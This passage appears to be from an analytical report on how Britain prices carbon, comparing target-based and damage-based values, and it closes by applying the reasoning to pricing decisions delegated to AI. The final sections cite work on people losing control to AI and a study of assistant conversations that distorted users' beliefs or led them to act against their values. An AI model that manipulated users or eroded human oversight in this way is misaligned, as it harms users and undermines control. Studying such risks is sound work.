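*Cᵢ*′(*qᵢ*) = *λ*.

The country uses cheaper measures in full and does not use more expensive ones. In the invented example, electric vans are the measure in partial use, and *λ* is £60. The multiplier, which is the target-consistent carbon value, is also how much the lowest total cost rises when the gap grows by one tonne.

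In an appraisal, the carbon price is the cost of the extra cuts a project makes necessary elsewhere. Suppose a new road would add 1,000 tonnes of emissions a year. If Britain keeps to its limit, someone else has to cut another 1,000 tonnes at £60 a tonne. The road therefore costs the country £60,000 a year in extra cuts, and its other net benefits should exceed that sum.

The price depends on the limit, regardless of how much harm a tonne does. The European Union had offered to raise its target for cutting emissions by 2020 from 20 to 30 per cent if other countries agreed to a climate deal. The Department of Energy and Climate Change's indicative run for the 30 per cent target gave a price of £92, even though Britain could buy credits for 24 million tonnes a year abroad. If baseline emissions were already below the limit, *λ* would be zero, and an extra tonne would cost nothing in the appraisal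 even though it would still warm the planet.

### Two limits and two prices

A tonne saved inside the European trading scheme, by contrast, did not change total emissions under the scheme. The scheme capped emissions from power stations and heavy industry across the EU, and firms needed an allowance for every tonne they emitted. When a British household used less electricity, its power station needed fewer allowances, and another firm in Europe could buy and use the spare ones. Britain therefore gained only the price of the allowances.

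The Department of Energy and Climate Change therefore published a separate traded price of £25 a tonne for 2020, with a range of £14 to £31. Reliable market prices were available only up to 2012, so the department took the figure from its own model of the allowance market and the range from different assumptions about fuel prices. The five outside forecasts it used for comparison were all higher, at £27 to £37. Officials preferred their own model because they could see and change its assumptions. That made it easier to keep the price consistent with other government forecasts, but it does not show that £25 was the better forecast.

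Each separate limit has its own multiplier. If Britain could have exchanged tonnes between the two limits, it would have cut one tonne less in transport or heating, at £60, and one tonne more in industry, at £25, saving £35 with no effect on the climate. It would have continued until the two prices were equal. European rules did not allow the exchange, so the prices remained different.

Averaging the two carbon prices would have led to worse decisions. At £42.50, officials would approve an electricity-saving scheme that cost £40 a tonne, although allowances cost only £25, and reject a £55 heating scheme that Britain needed to stay within its other limit. Andrew Sentance, an economist who reviewed a draft, objected that different prices in different sectors could deepen the distortions in the economy. The Department of Energy and Climate Change's economists replied that the two values were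 only for appraisal and did not imply support for the split. The split between the two limits did cause the waste, and the difference between the prices showed it.

The same reasoning would apply to floors on human authority. If courts and hospitals each had their own floor, and extra human decisions in one could not make up for a shortfall in the other, each would need its own price.

### Linking the price across years

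The Department of Energy and Climate Change calculated the £60 for 2020 alone and used an interest rate of 3.5 per cent to work back to prices for earlier years. Results from a separate cost curve for each year would have fluctuated. Britain also had no fixed limit for any single year, because each of its carbon budgets covered five years and European rules let a country save spare cuts for later or borrow from future years.

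This flexibility ties the prices together. Suppose that cutting a tonne costs £50 this year and will cost £60 next year. The government can cut an extra tonne now and one fewer next year, and the £10 it saves is far more than the interest on £50. As it moves more cuts forward, this year's cost rises and next year's falls. It has no reason to move any more when the price rises each year by exactly the rate of interest *r*:

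*pₜ*₊₁ = (1 + *r*)*pₜ*.

The 3.5 per cent was a market rate at which European banks lent to one another, and it included inflation. In constant 2009 prices, the published value rose by about 1.5 per cent a year, from £50 in 2008 to £60 in 2020. Paul Johnson, another reviewer, asked why officials had not used the Treasury's 3.5 per cent, which excludes inflation. They answered that they had matched the rate used for allowances. With the Treasury's rate, the 2008 value would have been about £40.

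For later years, the Department assumed that a worldwide carbon market would bring the traded and non-traded prices together by 2030. There is still no such market. The Department's own model gave averages of about £65 for 2030 and £255 for 2050. After comparing other models, it chose £70 and £200, with a range of 50 per cent either way. These figures depended heavily on the assumed market. On one emissions path, the model's 2030 price was £78 with free trade between the world's regions and £312 without it.

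A French committee under Alain Quinet had recently done a similar exercise. To fit the European targets, it recommended a value of €32 a tonne in 2010, rising to €100 in 2030 and €200 in 2050. Its members, who included economists and representatives of business, social and environmental interests, agreed on the €100 as a compromise, informed by three models. They took the 2010 value from an earlier report and raised it by 5.8 per cent a year to reach €100. After 2030 they used the French public discount rate of 4 per cent. The Department of Energy and Climate Change described its own long-run figures as broadly in line with the French ones. But the British price rose much more slowly up to 2020, so the two governments weighted early and late cuts differently while aiming at similar goals.

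Both countries planned to revisit their values at least every five years. In Britain, the non-traded and long-run values were due for review in 2011, after the government set its fourth carbon budget, and then every five years. The traded price would change about once a year, along with the fuel price forecasts. More frequent reviews would have kept the figures up to date, but officials would have judged similar projects by different prices.

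### Helm on past forecasts

Dieter Helm, an Oxford economist who reviewed the draft for the Department of Energy and Climate Change, criticised the cost estimates themselves. He wrote that past forecasts of abatement cost had proved "widely inaccurate", and he found it remarkable that the paper had not compared any of them with actual costs. His recent example was wind power, which had become more expensive than expected because of a fall in the pound, a shortage of manufacturing capacity and the cost of coping with intermittent supply.

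He also gave reasons to expect such errors. Governments get their cost estimates largely from firms that stand to gain from them. Research changes the technologies, so longer forecasts are more uncertain. The cost of one technology also depends on the rest of the energy system. He thought the technologies might be so different by 2050 that nobody could say whether the cost curve would rise over time.

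Economists at the Department of Energy and Climate Change accepted that abatement costs were uncertain but said damage costs were far more uncertain. They added the further runs in the annex but did not supply the comparison with past forecasts. Helm had blamed a model called MARKAL, and they pointed out that they had not used it to derive the values.

Helm had the stronger argument. The extra runs show what happens when analysts change assumptions they already doubt, such as the behaviour of drivers. A record of past errors would also show how often costs change for reasons nobody had considered. Later events supported him, though the error was in the opposite direction from his wind example. The UK government's *Valuation of greenhouse gas emissions* (2021) reported that the prices of renewable power and batteries had fallen further over ten years than forecasters predicted.

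Helm also complained that governments rarely choose the cheapest cuts, so a curve that assumes they will do so understates the real cost. The Department of Energy and Climate Change's own audit gives the example of the planned Renewable Heat Incentive, a subsidy for low-carbon heating. In draft assessments, every tonne it saved cost more than the official carbon price of the time. Officials replied that such subsidies also make later cuts cheaper. They may, but the carbon price can still no longer be read off the curve. The subsidy's expensive cuts provide part of the reduction the target requires, so the next tonne Britain needs to cut is cheaper than the curve implies, while the most expensive tonne it pays for costs more.

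### The 2021 revision

In June 2019 Britain replaced its 80 per cent target with a legal duty to reach net zero emissions by 2050. It had also signed the Paris Agreement, under which countries try to limit warming to 1.5°C, and was leaving the European trading scheme. The five-yearly reviews had not gone as planned. The UK government's account of the years after 2009 lists annual updates for inflation and allowance prices and an extension beyond 2050, but no new cost curve until the review carried out in 2020 and 2021.

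That review raised the value of a tonne emitted in 2020 to £241, more than triple the earlier figure of about £70 after adjusting for inflation (£60 in 2009 prices). Cheaper technology should have lowered the value, but the target had tightened, and reaching net zero requires much more expensive cuts than an 80 per cent reduction does.

The method had also changed. In 2009 officials had derived the 2020 price from the gap between Britain's expected emissions and its target, and from a list of possible British cuts. In 2021 they started from a world price for 2040. They used models that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had assembled for paths in which warming exceeds 1.5°C only slightly and returns to that level by 2100. The median carbon price in these models was £326 in 2040. Officials then assumed that the price grows by 1.5 per cent a year above inflation, and worked backwards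 to 2020 and forwards to 2050.

The starting point mattered a great deal. The UK government published median prices for 2030 as well as 2040, along with results from its own model. Applying the same 1.5 per cent growth to each gives the following values.

| Starting point | Price in that year (£ per tonne) | Implied value for 2020 (£ per tonne) |
|---|---|---|
| Government model, 2030 | 147 | 127 |
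| Panel median, 2030 | 163 | 140 |
| Panel median, 2040 (adopted) | 326 | 241 |
| Government model, 2040 | 576 | 428 |

The growth rate mattered as much. The Panel's median doubles between 2030 and 2040, growing about 7 per cent a year. At that rate, the £326 for 2040 would imply only about £80 for 2020, not far above the old value of £70. Officials chose slower growth of 1.5 per cent a year because British targets require more early action than the world's do, and because many of the necessary investments take a long time to build. Those are sound reasons for a higher price in the early years, but they don't justify 1.5 per cent in particular, and the UK government called that rate "indicative". The rise from £70 to £241 therefore doesn't measure how much harder net zero is than an 80 per cent cut.

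The new series also ended the separate traded value in appraisal. Britain now had its own trading scheme, and the government expected to need further measures in the sectors under its cap. Officials must value every tonne at the same rate, and allow for any carbon price firms already pay so that they don't count it twice.

### Current values

The Regulatory Policy Committee's *Carbon valuation* (2025) lists the official value in December 2025 as £273 for a tonne emitted in 2025 and £398 for one emitted in 2050, in 2022 prices. These are the 2021 figures adjusted for inflation. The range is still 50 per cent either way, so the 2025 value could be anywhere from about £137 to £410. In two recent examples from the Committee, which checks the evidence behind new regulations, carbon savings added £153 million to the benefits of a regulation on clean heating, and extra emissions added £70 million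 to the costs of one that helps poorer households with their energy bills.

A search up to late October 2026 found no new series. The Scottish Government's *Scottish City Region and Growth Deals*, guidance for publicly funded projects, states that the British values have not changed. However, a review is due. The UK government promised one every five years, in step with the carbon budgets, and its *Carbon budget and growth delivery plan* says it had to set the seventh budget by June 2026.

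Changing the discount rate changes how much a future tonne counts in an appraisal, even if its official value stays the same. In October 2026 HM Treasury changed the approach to discounting in its appraisal manual, *The Green Book* (2013). At the long-standing rate of 3.5 per cent, the £398 for a tonne saved in 2050 is worth about £168 in 2025.

The government still publishes a second set of figures, which helps analysts estimate what firms will spend on allowances (the energy department, DESNZ, *Traded carbon values used for modelling purposes, 2025*, 2026). The market price averaged £58.15 a tonne between July and September 2026 (SteelOrbis, *UK publishes illustrative CBAM rate and default emissions values*, 2026), about a fifth of the official appraisal value for the year. A firm that can buy an allowance for £58 has no financial reason to make a cut that costs £100 a tonne, although an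 official using the appraisal value would approve it.

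## Choosing between the two kinds of carbon price

Britain values a tonne of carbon dioxide by the cost of cutting emissions, while the United States, until 2025, valued it by the damage it does. Either method can be right, because officials need carbon prices for more than one purpose. Helm (2007), in *Peer Review*, advised the British government to state first which questions it wanted to use its price to answer. His examples included how to meet the targets for 2010, 2020 and 2050 at least cost, and what the targets for 2020 and 2050 should be.

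The two prices can lead to opposite decisions about the same project. Suppose a tonne of emissions does £30 of damage, and a country must make cuts costing up to £60 a tonne to meet its target. A heating scheme that saves emissions for £50 a tonne would cost more than the damage it prevents. But if the country is going to meet its target anyway, rejecting the scheme means paying £60 a tonne for the same saving elsewhere. A government can use the damage-based price to judge whether a cut is worth making at all, and the target-based price to judge whether it belongs in the cheapest plan for meeting the target.

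### Why a target cannot justify itself

The Department of Energy and Climate Change (DECC) warned that officials could not use a target-consistent value to set targets, because the reasoning would be circular. The invented country with a baseline of 6 million tonnes, whose two prices met at £30, illustrates the problem. Suppose an official there judges each possible target by valuing every tonne saved at the target-consistent value and subtracting the cost of the cuts.

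| Emissions target (million tonnes) | Target-consistent value (£ per tonne) | Net gain using that value (£ million) | Net gain using actual damage (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 50 |
| 3 | 30 | 45 | 90 |
| 1 | 50 | 125 | 50 |
| 0 | 60 | 180 | 0 |

On the official's method, a tighter target always looks better. Zero emissions looks best of all, although at that point the cuts cost as much as the damage they prevent. Other figures would lead to the same result. If the country cuts *q* tonnes and values each at the marginal cost *C*′(*q*), the apparent gain is

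*qC*′(*q*) − *C*(*q*),

and cutting a little more raises it at the rate *qC*″(*q*). This is positive whenever marginal cost is rising. Damage doesn't appear in the formula, so nothing about the climate could ever make the official stop.

The social cost of carbon, by contrast, does not depend on the emissions target. Evans and colleagues point out that it would have been the same before and after Britain adopted its net zero target, so the new target would not have changed the appraisal of any project. They count this against using the social cost of carbon for individual projects, but it is an advantage when judging a target, because the measure has to be independent of the target.

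### Reasons to start from a target

Seven reviewers commented on a draft of the 2009 method, and none opposed the move to target-consistent values. Paul Ekins, a professor of energy policy, called the damage-based price "theoretically inappropriate and unsound" in *Peer Review*. He argued that a measure of the harm from one more tonne is no use if a small rise in emissions might cause a sudden jump in damage, and that this possibility is the main reason people worry about climate change.

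His argument works best when people know where the jump is. Suppose an ice sheet will collapse, at a cost of £50 trillion, once the world has emitted another 500 billion tonnes. The tonne that crosses the threshold does all of this harm, so no single price per tonne can describe it, but a limit just below 500 billion tonnes would prevent the collapse. Now suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in the next trillion tonnes. Each tonne has a 1 in a trillion chance of triggering the collapse, so its expected harm is £50. Ekins was therefore wrong to think that a possible jump rules out a price. But this price depends on guesses about both the damage and the threshold's location, and a government might reasonably prefer not to rely on it.

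He also pointed to the government's appraisal of a third runway at Heathrow airport, which assumed that a strong world agreement would hold emissions down. That assumption produced a low damage-based price, which made the runway look economically worthwhile. If other countries approved similar projects on the same reasoning, the low emissions behind the price could never come about. On the Stern Review's figures, expecting the world to stabilise at 550 parts per million rather than continue as before cuts a project's climate cost by almost two-thirds. Paul Johnson (2009), in *Review of DECC draft*, likewise saw a clear problem with a price that may be lower when targets are stricter.

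Ekins expected officials to find target-consistent values easier to correct. If a measure saved less carbon than predicted, they would turn to more expensive measures and raise the value. Any change to the damage-based price could lead to long disputes between interest groups, each with a defensible position. However, Britain did not estimate a new cost curve until its review of 2020 and 2021, so the government made little use of this advantage.

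Frank Ackerman (2009), in *Comments on "Carbon Valuation in UK Policy Appraisal"*, rejected damage estimates even for setting targets. He objected that they are uncertain, that they depend on discount rates, and that the most important losses, including human lives, species, and irreplaceable places, have no meaningful price. He proposed that governments instead choose a tolerably low risk of catastrophe, set a limit that achieves it, and then look for the cheapest emissions cuts.

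DECC's economists replied to Ackerman in their *Response of Government Economists to Peer Reviewers Comments* that nobody could tell whether a target was appropriate without some assessment of damage, and that the precautionary principle supplies no method for doing so. They had a good point. The Committee on Climate Change wanted to keep the chance of 4°C of warming below 1 per cent. To choose between 1 per cent and 0.1 per cent, it would have had to decide whether the extra safety was worth the extra cost, which is a judgement about damage even if nobody expresses it in pounds. Ackerman was right, though, that the committee could make this judgement without a social cost of carbon.

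He preferred abatement costs because they concern things that people buy and sell, but he warned that these costs are unstable too. The net cost of a measure is what people pay for it minus the value of the energy it saves, so it changes with energy prices. In the year before he wrote, oil had sold for more than $120 a barrel and for less than $40. If a measure costs £100 for each tonne of emissions it avoids and cuts fuel bills by £80, the net cost is £20. If the fuel price halves, the net cost triples to £60, even though the technology and the climate are the same.

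The government also made an argument about free riding, in which a country leaves others to cut emissions while sharing the benefit. The Department of Energy and Climate Change feared that if every country calculated its own social cost of carbon, the estimates would differ widely and might not match what they had agreed to do. A government that takes its price from an agreed target can't use a low damage estimate to excuse inaction. But a country that wants to free-ride can still insist on a weak target, so the argument depends on how countries negotiate their targets.

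### Weitzman on prices and quantities

A government also has to decide whether to fix the price of emissions or their quantity without knowing exactly what cuts will cost. Martin Weitzman analysed this choice in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974). The government can order a certain cut and accept whatever it costs, or it can set a price, such as a tax, let firms decide how much to cut, and accept whatever emissions remain.

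Suppose a government's best plan is to cut emissions by 3 million tonnes, because it expects marginal cost and marginal damage to both be £30 a tonne at that point. Marginal cost rises by £10 with each million tonnes cut. After the government commits to a quantity or a price, every cut turns out to cost £10 a tonne more than expected. Under a fixed quantity, firms still cut 3 million tonnes, and the last tonne costs £40. Under a tax fixed at £30 a tonne, they stop at 2 million tonnes, because any further cut would cost them more than the tax.

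Which mistake is worse depends on how quickly damage rises as firms cut less. Suppose marginal damage rises by £40 for each extra million tonnes emitted. Under the fixed price, firms then emit a tonne that does £70 of harm and would have cost £30 to prevent. A government that knew the costs would have chosen a cut of 2.8 million tonnes, so the fixed quantity was nearly right. If marginal damage rises by only £2.50 for each extra million tonnes, the best cut is 2.2 million tonnes, and the fixed price comes closer to it.

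| Rise in marginal damage per million tonnes left uncut (£ per tonne) | Best cut at the true cost (million tonnes) | Loss with a fixed quantity (£ million) | Loss with a fixed price (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.50 | 2.2 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 40 | 2.8 | 1 | 16 |

The losses are the same if cuts turn out to be £10 cheaper than expected. In general, let *c* be the slope of marginal cost, *b* the slope of marginal damage and *σ*² the variance of the error in the cost forecast. The expected advantage of a fixed price over a fixed quantity is

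*σ*²(*c* − *b*) / 2*c*².

A fixed price does better than a fixed quantity when *b* is smaller than *c*, and worse when *b* is larger. The formula assumes straight lines and errors in cost that are unrelated to errors in damage.

Uncertainty about the level of damage does not appear in the formula. If each tonne turns out to do £20 more harm than expected, firms will not cut more under either the order or the tax, so both instruments fall short of the ideal cut by the same amount. DECC's complaint that damage is very hard to estimate is a reason to distrust any price or quantity that officials derive from a damage estimate, but it is not in itself a reason to prefer a quantity.

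For carbon, the choice between a price and a limit depends on the period and the area. A single year of British emissions hardly changes the concentration of greenhouse gases, so each tonne does almost the same harm whether Britain emits a little more or a little less that year. This favours a price. Over a century, world emissions could push the climate past a threshold, after which damage might rise steeply. Weitzman's argument therefore supports a limit on the world's cumulative emissions more strongly than a strict cap on one country in one year. It also supports letting countries move cuts between years, as Britain's five-year budgets do.

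Weitzman compared instruments that firms must obey, whereas nobody has to pay a shadow price. A target-consistent value works like a fixed quantity only if officials revise it as they learn what cuts cost. If they keep using £60 for years after costs have risen, they will approve too few cuts, just as firms make too few under a fixed tax, and ministers will have to cut the remaining tonnes some other way.

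### Reasons to keep estimating damage

Kirk Hamilton, a World Bank economist, objected in *Comments on Carbon Valuation in UK Policy Appraisal* that an appraisal without the social cost of carbon is "closer to a financial analysis" than an economic one. A company planning a factory counts what it must pay for emission permits, however much or little harm the emissions do. In his view, officials who used the permit price, or the tax needed to reach a target, would be doing much the same. Johnson similarly doubted that the cost of the most expensive cut needed to meet a target was an economic value in the usual sense, since economists normally value a harmful side effect at its cost to society.

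Hamilton's objection can be answered if the emissions limit holds. A new road then requires an extra cut elsewhere, which uses labour and materials that society could have used for something else. That is an economic cost in the ordinary sense. If the government would instead let emissions exceed the limit, the cost is the damage that the road's emissions do. The objection is therefore stronger the more reason there is to expect governments to miss their targets.

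He also saw a risk to the government's reputation. If its own research put the social cost of carbon above the values used in appraisal, it would appear to approve projects that harmed the climate. With a firm limit on emissions, the projects would not raise the total, so critics would be wrong to blame the projects but would have good reason to ask why the limit was so loose.

Helm wanted officials to make that comparison routinely. In a second review in 2009 (Helm, in *Peer Review*), he accepted target-consistent values for finding the cheapest way to meet a target, but argued that the government also needed the social cost of carbon to check the target itself. If damage per tonne is far below the cost of the last cut needed to meet the target, the target is probably too strict. The larger the gap, the less investors can trust the government to keep the target.

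This check settles little when applied to recent figures. For a tonne emitted in 2020, Britain's value is £241 and the Biden administration's is $190, or about £150 at the exchange rate of the time. On Helm's test, either the British target is too strict or the American estimate is too low, but we can't tell which from the comparison. The £150 also lies within Britain's own range of 50 per cent either way. The check would be more informative for a target that required cuts costing £2,000 a tonne, because few mainstream damage estimates come near that.

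Helm had another reason for considering the damage. British targets cover emissions from production in Britain, including production for export, but not emissions from making imported goods. If a steelworks closes and builders import the same steel, British emissions fall while world emissions may rise. The government would then be closer to its target, and its carbon price might fall, with no benefit to the climate. DECC's economists replied that this was a problem with the international rules for counting emissions, not with the method of appraisal. They were right, but a price derived from a limit still does not reflect any emissions the limit leaves out.

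### The dispute over net zero prices

The argument revived when governments began to adopt net zero targets. Noah Kaufman and four colleagues proposed a new version of the target-based price in *A near-term to net zero alternative to the social cost of carbon for setting carbon prices* (2020). They calculated only the prices needed over roughly the next ten years to put a country on course for net zero, so they didn't have to guess what the last and hardest cuts would cost decades from now. For an American target of net zero by 2050, they estimated a price of $34 to $64 a ton in 2025.

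Nicholas Stern, who led the Stern Review, and Joseph Stiglitz, a Nobel prize-winning economist, also argued for prices based on targets. In a later paper with colleagues, *A Social Cost of Carbon Consistent with a Net-Zero Climate Goal* (2022), they criticised the interim American values of $62 for 2030 and $85 for 2050 as too low to reach net zero. They also noted that, under the standard damage models, the best policy accepts 3.5°C to 4°C of warming. Governments knew these results when they agreed in Paris to stay well below 2°C. Stern, Stiglitz and their colleagues treated that agreement as a considered judgement about risks that the models leave out.

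Aldy, Kotchen and colleagues (2021) defended the social cost of carbon, which American agencies had used in 60 regulatory analyses between 2008 and 2019. They objected to calling a target-consistent price an estimate of the social cost, because it estimates costs without accounting for benefits. They were right, and this weakens the complaint about the interim values. A damage estimate can be lower than the price needed to meet a target without being wrong. If it is wrong, it must be because it leaves out damage, as Stern and Stiglitz also claimed.

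Their main objection was that politicians choose the target. The first Trump administration had no climate target, so its target-consistent price would have been zero. They expected the social cost of carbon to be harder to manipulate, especially if scientists regularly reviewed the method. But that administration had already cut the figure for 2030 to $8 by ignoring damage abroad, according to Stern and colleagues, and in 2025 the second Trump administration told agencies to stop using the social cost almost entirely. Britain's net zero target is in an Act of Parliament, so a minister can't remove it alone. Whether a price survives a change of government seems to depend more on its legal status than on how economists derived it.

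Aldy and his colleagues also argued that target-based prices are the more uncertain of the two, because they depend on future policies and on technologies that are not yet on the market. They cited an IPCC report in which the carbon price needed to limit warming to 1.5°C ranged from $135 to $5,500 a ton. Evans and colleagues cited work from the same report to support the opposite conclusion, that target-based estimates generally cover a narrower range than damage-based ones.

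The two comparisons cover different things. Aldy and his colleagues compared target-based prices from many models with the American government's damage estimates, for which officials used only three models and chose the discount rates in advance. Those estimates leave out most of the ethical disagreement about damage. Evans and colleagues report that Germany's environment agency valued a tonne emitted in 2016 at €180 if people's welfare counts for 1 per cent less with each year into the future, and at €640 if it counts equally in every year. Near-term target prices, like those of Kaufman and his colleagues, also avoid much of the uncertainty about technology, though they still depend on oil prices and other government policies.

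A third, legal objection applies only to the United States. A federal court ruled in 2008 that fuel economy standards must account for the benefits of cutting emissions, and presidents of both parties had ordered agencies to compare the costs of major regulations with their benefits. A price based only on costs could not meet those requirements.

Finally, Aldy and his colleagues reversed DECC's argument about free riding. They called the target-based approach inward-looking because each country considers only its own target, whereas a country that uses the social cost of carbon counts the harm its emissions do everywhere. Each side described its own method as a cooperative government would use it. But a selfish government can leave foreign damage out of the social cost, as the United States has done, or adopt a weak target. Neither price prevents free riding unless countries also agree to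 count global damage or to divide the cuts fairly.

Stern and colleagues also suggested a way to combine the methods, by running a damage model with an upper limit on the concentration of greenhouse gases. In the notation used earlier, where *D* is damage and *B* is baseline emissions, the cheapest plan that keeps to a binding limit satisfies

*C*′(*q*) = *D*′(*B* − *q*) + *μ*.

The extra term *μ* is what the country pays per tonne, beyond the modelled damage, to stay within the limit. When the invented country adopts a target of 2 million tonnes, its marginal cost is £40 and its marginal damage is £20, so *μ* is £20. If its legislators chose the target because they fear a catastrophe that the model omits, that £20 is the price per tonne they have put on that risk. If a government published the modelled damage and *μ* separately, people could see how much of its carbon price came from the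 model and how much from political judgement.

The 2021 article *Keep Climate Policy Focused on the Social Cost of Carbon* defended basing carbon prices on damages. The White House abandoned that policy in 2025, the same year a volume of Robert Stavins's papers reprinted the article. In Britain, the Regulatory Policy Committee was still defending prices based on targets in December 2025, partly on the grounds that damage estimates are highly uncertain.

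### Britain's division of labour

Under British policy since 2009, damage estimates, climate science and judgements about risk inform the emissions target. Officials then derive a carbon price from the target and use it to appraise individual projects. The Department of Energy and Climate Change held that if the price turned out to be far above or below the likely damage, the government should change the target and not the price alone.

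DECC's economists applied the same rule to the timing of cuts. In *Peer Review of the Proposed Revised Approach to Carbon Valuation*, Paul Watkiss (2009) noted that the draft valued a tonne of emissions covered by the European trading scheme at £26 in 2020, but any tonne at £70 in 2030. He feared that low early values would encourage Britain to build power stations and factories that would make later cuts extremely difficult. The economists answered that if the early limits were too weak, the government should tighten them rather than change the valuation method.

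Evidence about damages guides the choice of target without determining it. Watkiss pointed out that Britain had not based its targets on the social cost of carbon, and he thought the draft placed too much confidence in that figure. The economists agreed to rely less on a single value when judging targets, and more on evidence about particular impacts and on assessments of risk.

Watkiss also objected to adding the health damage from air pollution to the cost of each measure, because this combined a damage-based price for air pollution with a target-based price for carbon. This is less inconsistent than he suggested, because a government can sensibly look for the plan that keeps carbon within its limit at the lowest total cost to society, including ill health. His stronger criticism was that officials had counted air pollution but not noise or road accidents, which could also change the order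 of the measures and so the price.

The division of labour works only if the target is reasonable. Evans and colleagues recommended that Britain keep its method because they presumed that net zero is broadly in line with what is best for society, but they warned that the method may not suit countries with weaker targets. They had rated the social cost of carbon poor on robustness and on alignment with government policy. The poor rating on alignment was almost inevitable, because the social cost doesn't depend on the government's target. That rating is a reason not to use the social cost when appraising a British road, but it is not a reason to disregard it when deciding whether Britain should have a net zero target.

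### Which price a question needs

An analyst can usually choose between the prices by asking what would happen to total emissions if a project added one more tonne.

| Decision | Price to use | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to aim for net zero in 2050 or 2060 | Social cost of carbon, alongside evidence on catastrophic risk | The limit itself is in question |
| Whether to build a road in a country that will keep to a sound limit | Target-consistent value | Someone else must cut a tonne to make room |
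| Whether to build the same road in a country with no limit, or one it will ignore | Social cost of carbon | The extra tonne stays in the atmosphere |
| Whether to approve a programme large enough to use up much of the national limit | A target-consistent value recalculated with the programme included | The programme changes the cost of the last cut |

Many real limits fall between the second and third rows, because a government will enforce them only in part. Suppose other people will offset a share *s* of each extra tonne. The cost of that tonne is then

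*s* × target-consistent value + (1 − *s*) × social cost of carbon.

If the target-consistent value is £60, the social cost is £30 and 80 per cent of the tonne is offset, the cost is £54 (80 per cent of £60 plus 20 per cent of £30). If none of the tonne is offset, the target doesn't affect the cost, which is the £30 of damage.

A floor on human decision authority could likewise supply a price for delegating a decision only if, once a domain had reached its floor, handing one more decision to an AI system meant that people had to keep or take back another. If an organisation could delegate the decision without anyone having to make up for it, an analyst would have to price the delegation by estimating the harm from the lost authority.

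## Estimating the damage from one delegated decision

An analyst could try to price a delegated decision the way economists price a tonne of carbon dioxide, by comparing two model runs that differ by a single decision. Economists have at least a rough model for each step of the carbon calculation, but most steps of the delegation calculation have no model.

### The steps of the calculation

The analyst starts from a baseline, here a forecast of how many decisions people will delegate each year, and adds one decision to it. Carbon modellers can draw on national emissions records, and their unit is uniform, because a tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect whether it comes from a car or a cement works. There is no comparable record of delegated decisions, and their effects differ enormously. Filtering an email and refusing a prisoner parole each count as one decision, so a single average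 price would be too high for the email and too low for the parole ruling.

The next step is to estimate the change in human control. Physics links emissions to temperature, which anyone can measure, but researchers have not agreed on what to measure for control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes the discussion as "both diverse and divided". Some work is about misaligned models that undermine human control, some about tendencies such as deception, and some about civilisation as a whole. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that gradual disempowerment still needs a formal definition, even within military systems, and warns that people may not notice small losses of control until they have given up their authority.

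*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines a concept close to human decision authority, namely people's practical ability, through their institutions, to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. But the definition doesn't include a scale for measuring that ability. If judges overturn 5 per cent of an AI system's rulings in one court and 1 per cent in another, the second court's judges may have less control, or their system may make fewer mistakes.

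The analyst then needs an equivalent of the damage function that links lost control to harm. Climate economists have some evidence about the harm from low levels of warming. For control, the relationship may have a threshold. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent only if people lose both their influence and any realistic means of restoring it, so ordinary delegation does not qualify. One more delegated decision might therefore do almost no harm until people are close to the point where they can no longer take decisions back. Once they had passed that point and the loss was complete, another delegated decision would do no further harm, so the damage-based price would fall to zero.

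Valuing the harm is also harder because self-government, unlike crops and buildings, has no market price. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, faced this problem when they asked experts to rate 24 AI risks on one scale of severity. The top level included more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion, and authoritarian lock-in. They acknowledged that lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths. At an illustrative £2 million per life, a million deaths would come to £2 trillion and 100 million to £200 trillion.

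Only the last step, discounting, carries over unchanged from the carbon calculation, but the estimate is far more sensitive to the discount rate when the loss is permanent.

### A price from invented figures

Suppose that another billion delegated decisions would raise the chance of a lasting loss of control by between 0.001 and 0.1 percentage points, and that such a loss would do damage worth between £10 trillion and £1,000 trillion today. These figures are invented. The price of one decision is the rise in the chance times the value of the damage, divided by a billion.

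| Rise in the chance per billion decisions (percentage points) | Price if the loss is worth £10 trillion | Price if the loss is worth £1,000 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | £0.10 | £10 |
| 0.1 | £10 | £1,000 |

The price runs from 10p to £1,000, a factor of 10,000, because each of the two inputs varies by a factor of 100. Averaging does not help much. If the four results were equally likely, the mean would be about £255, and almost all of it would come from the £1,000 case, much as the worst climate outcomes dominate the average in Weitzman's analysis.

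Dividing by a billion also assumes that every decision adds equally to the risk. This cannot hold indefinitely at the upper figure, because a trillion further decisions would raise the chance by 100 percentage points. The average effect of a decision must therefore fall as the world delegates more of them.

Research could narrow the first input somewhat. Investigators could count delegated decisions, record how often people overturn them, and test how long an organisation needs to resume work it has handed over. They could not observe how often societies lose control permanently, because there are no past cases. Even if they narrowed the rise in the chance of permanent loss to between 0.003 and 0.03 percentage points, the price would still run from 30p to £300. Surveys of how much people would pay to keep their authority could inform the second input, but part of that input's range comes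 from ethical choices that no survey can settle.

### Harm to users of AI assistants

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) is the largest study of how AI assistants affect people's judgement. It was conducted by Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, and analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It looked for three ways a conversation could disempower a user: distorting the user's beliefs about reality, replacing their value judgements, or leading them to act against their own values. One AI model screened out irrelevant conversations and another graded the rest on a four-level scale. Over 95 per cent of the second model's grades were within one level of a human's.

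Severe potential for harm was rare. The most common kind, distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of harm, compared with under 1 per cent of those about software.

The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, in some cases conspiracy theories that they then acted on. In 0.018 per cent, users had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. These rates are probably too low, because the researchers saw each conversation in isolation and few people return to an assistant to report a regret. The study covers only one company's product, and the company used its own models for the grading.

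In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was a change in the models, in the users, or in which users leave ratings.

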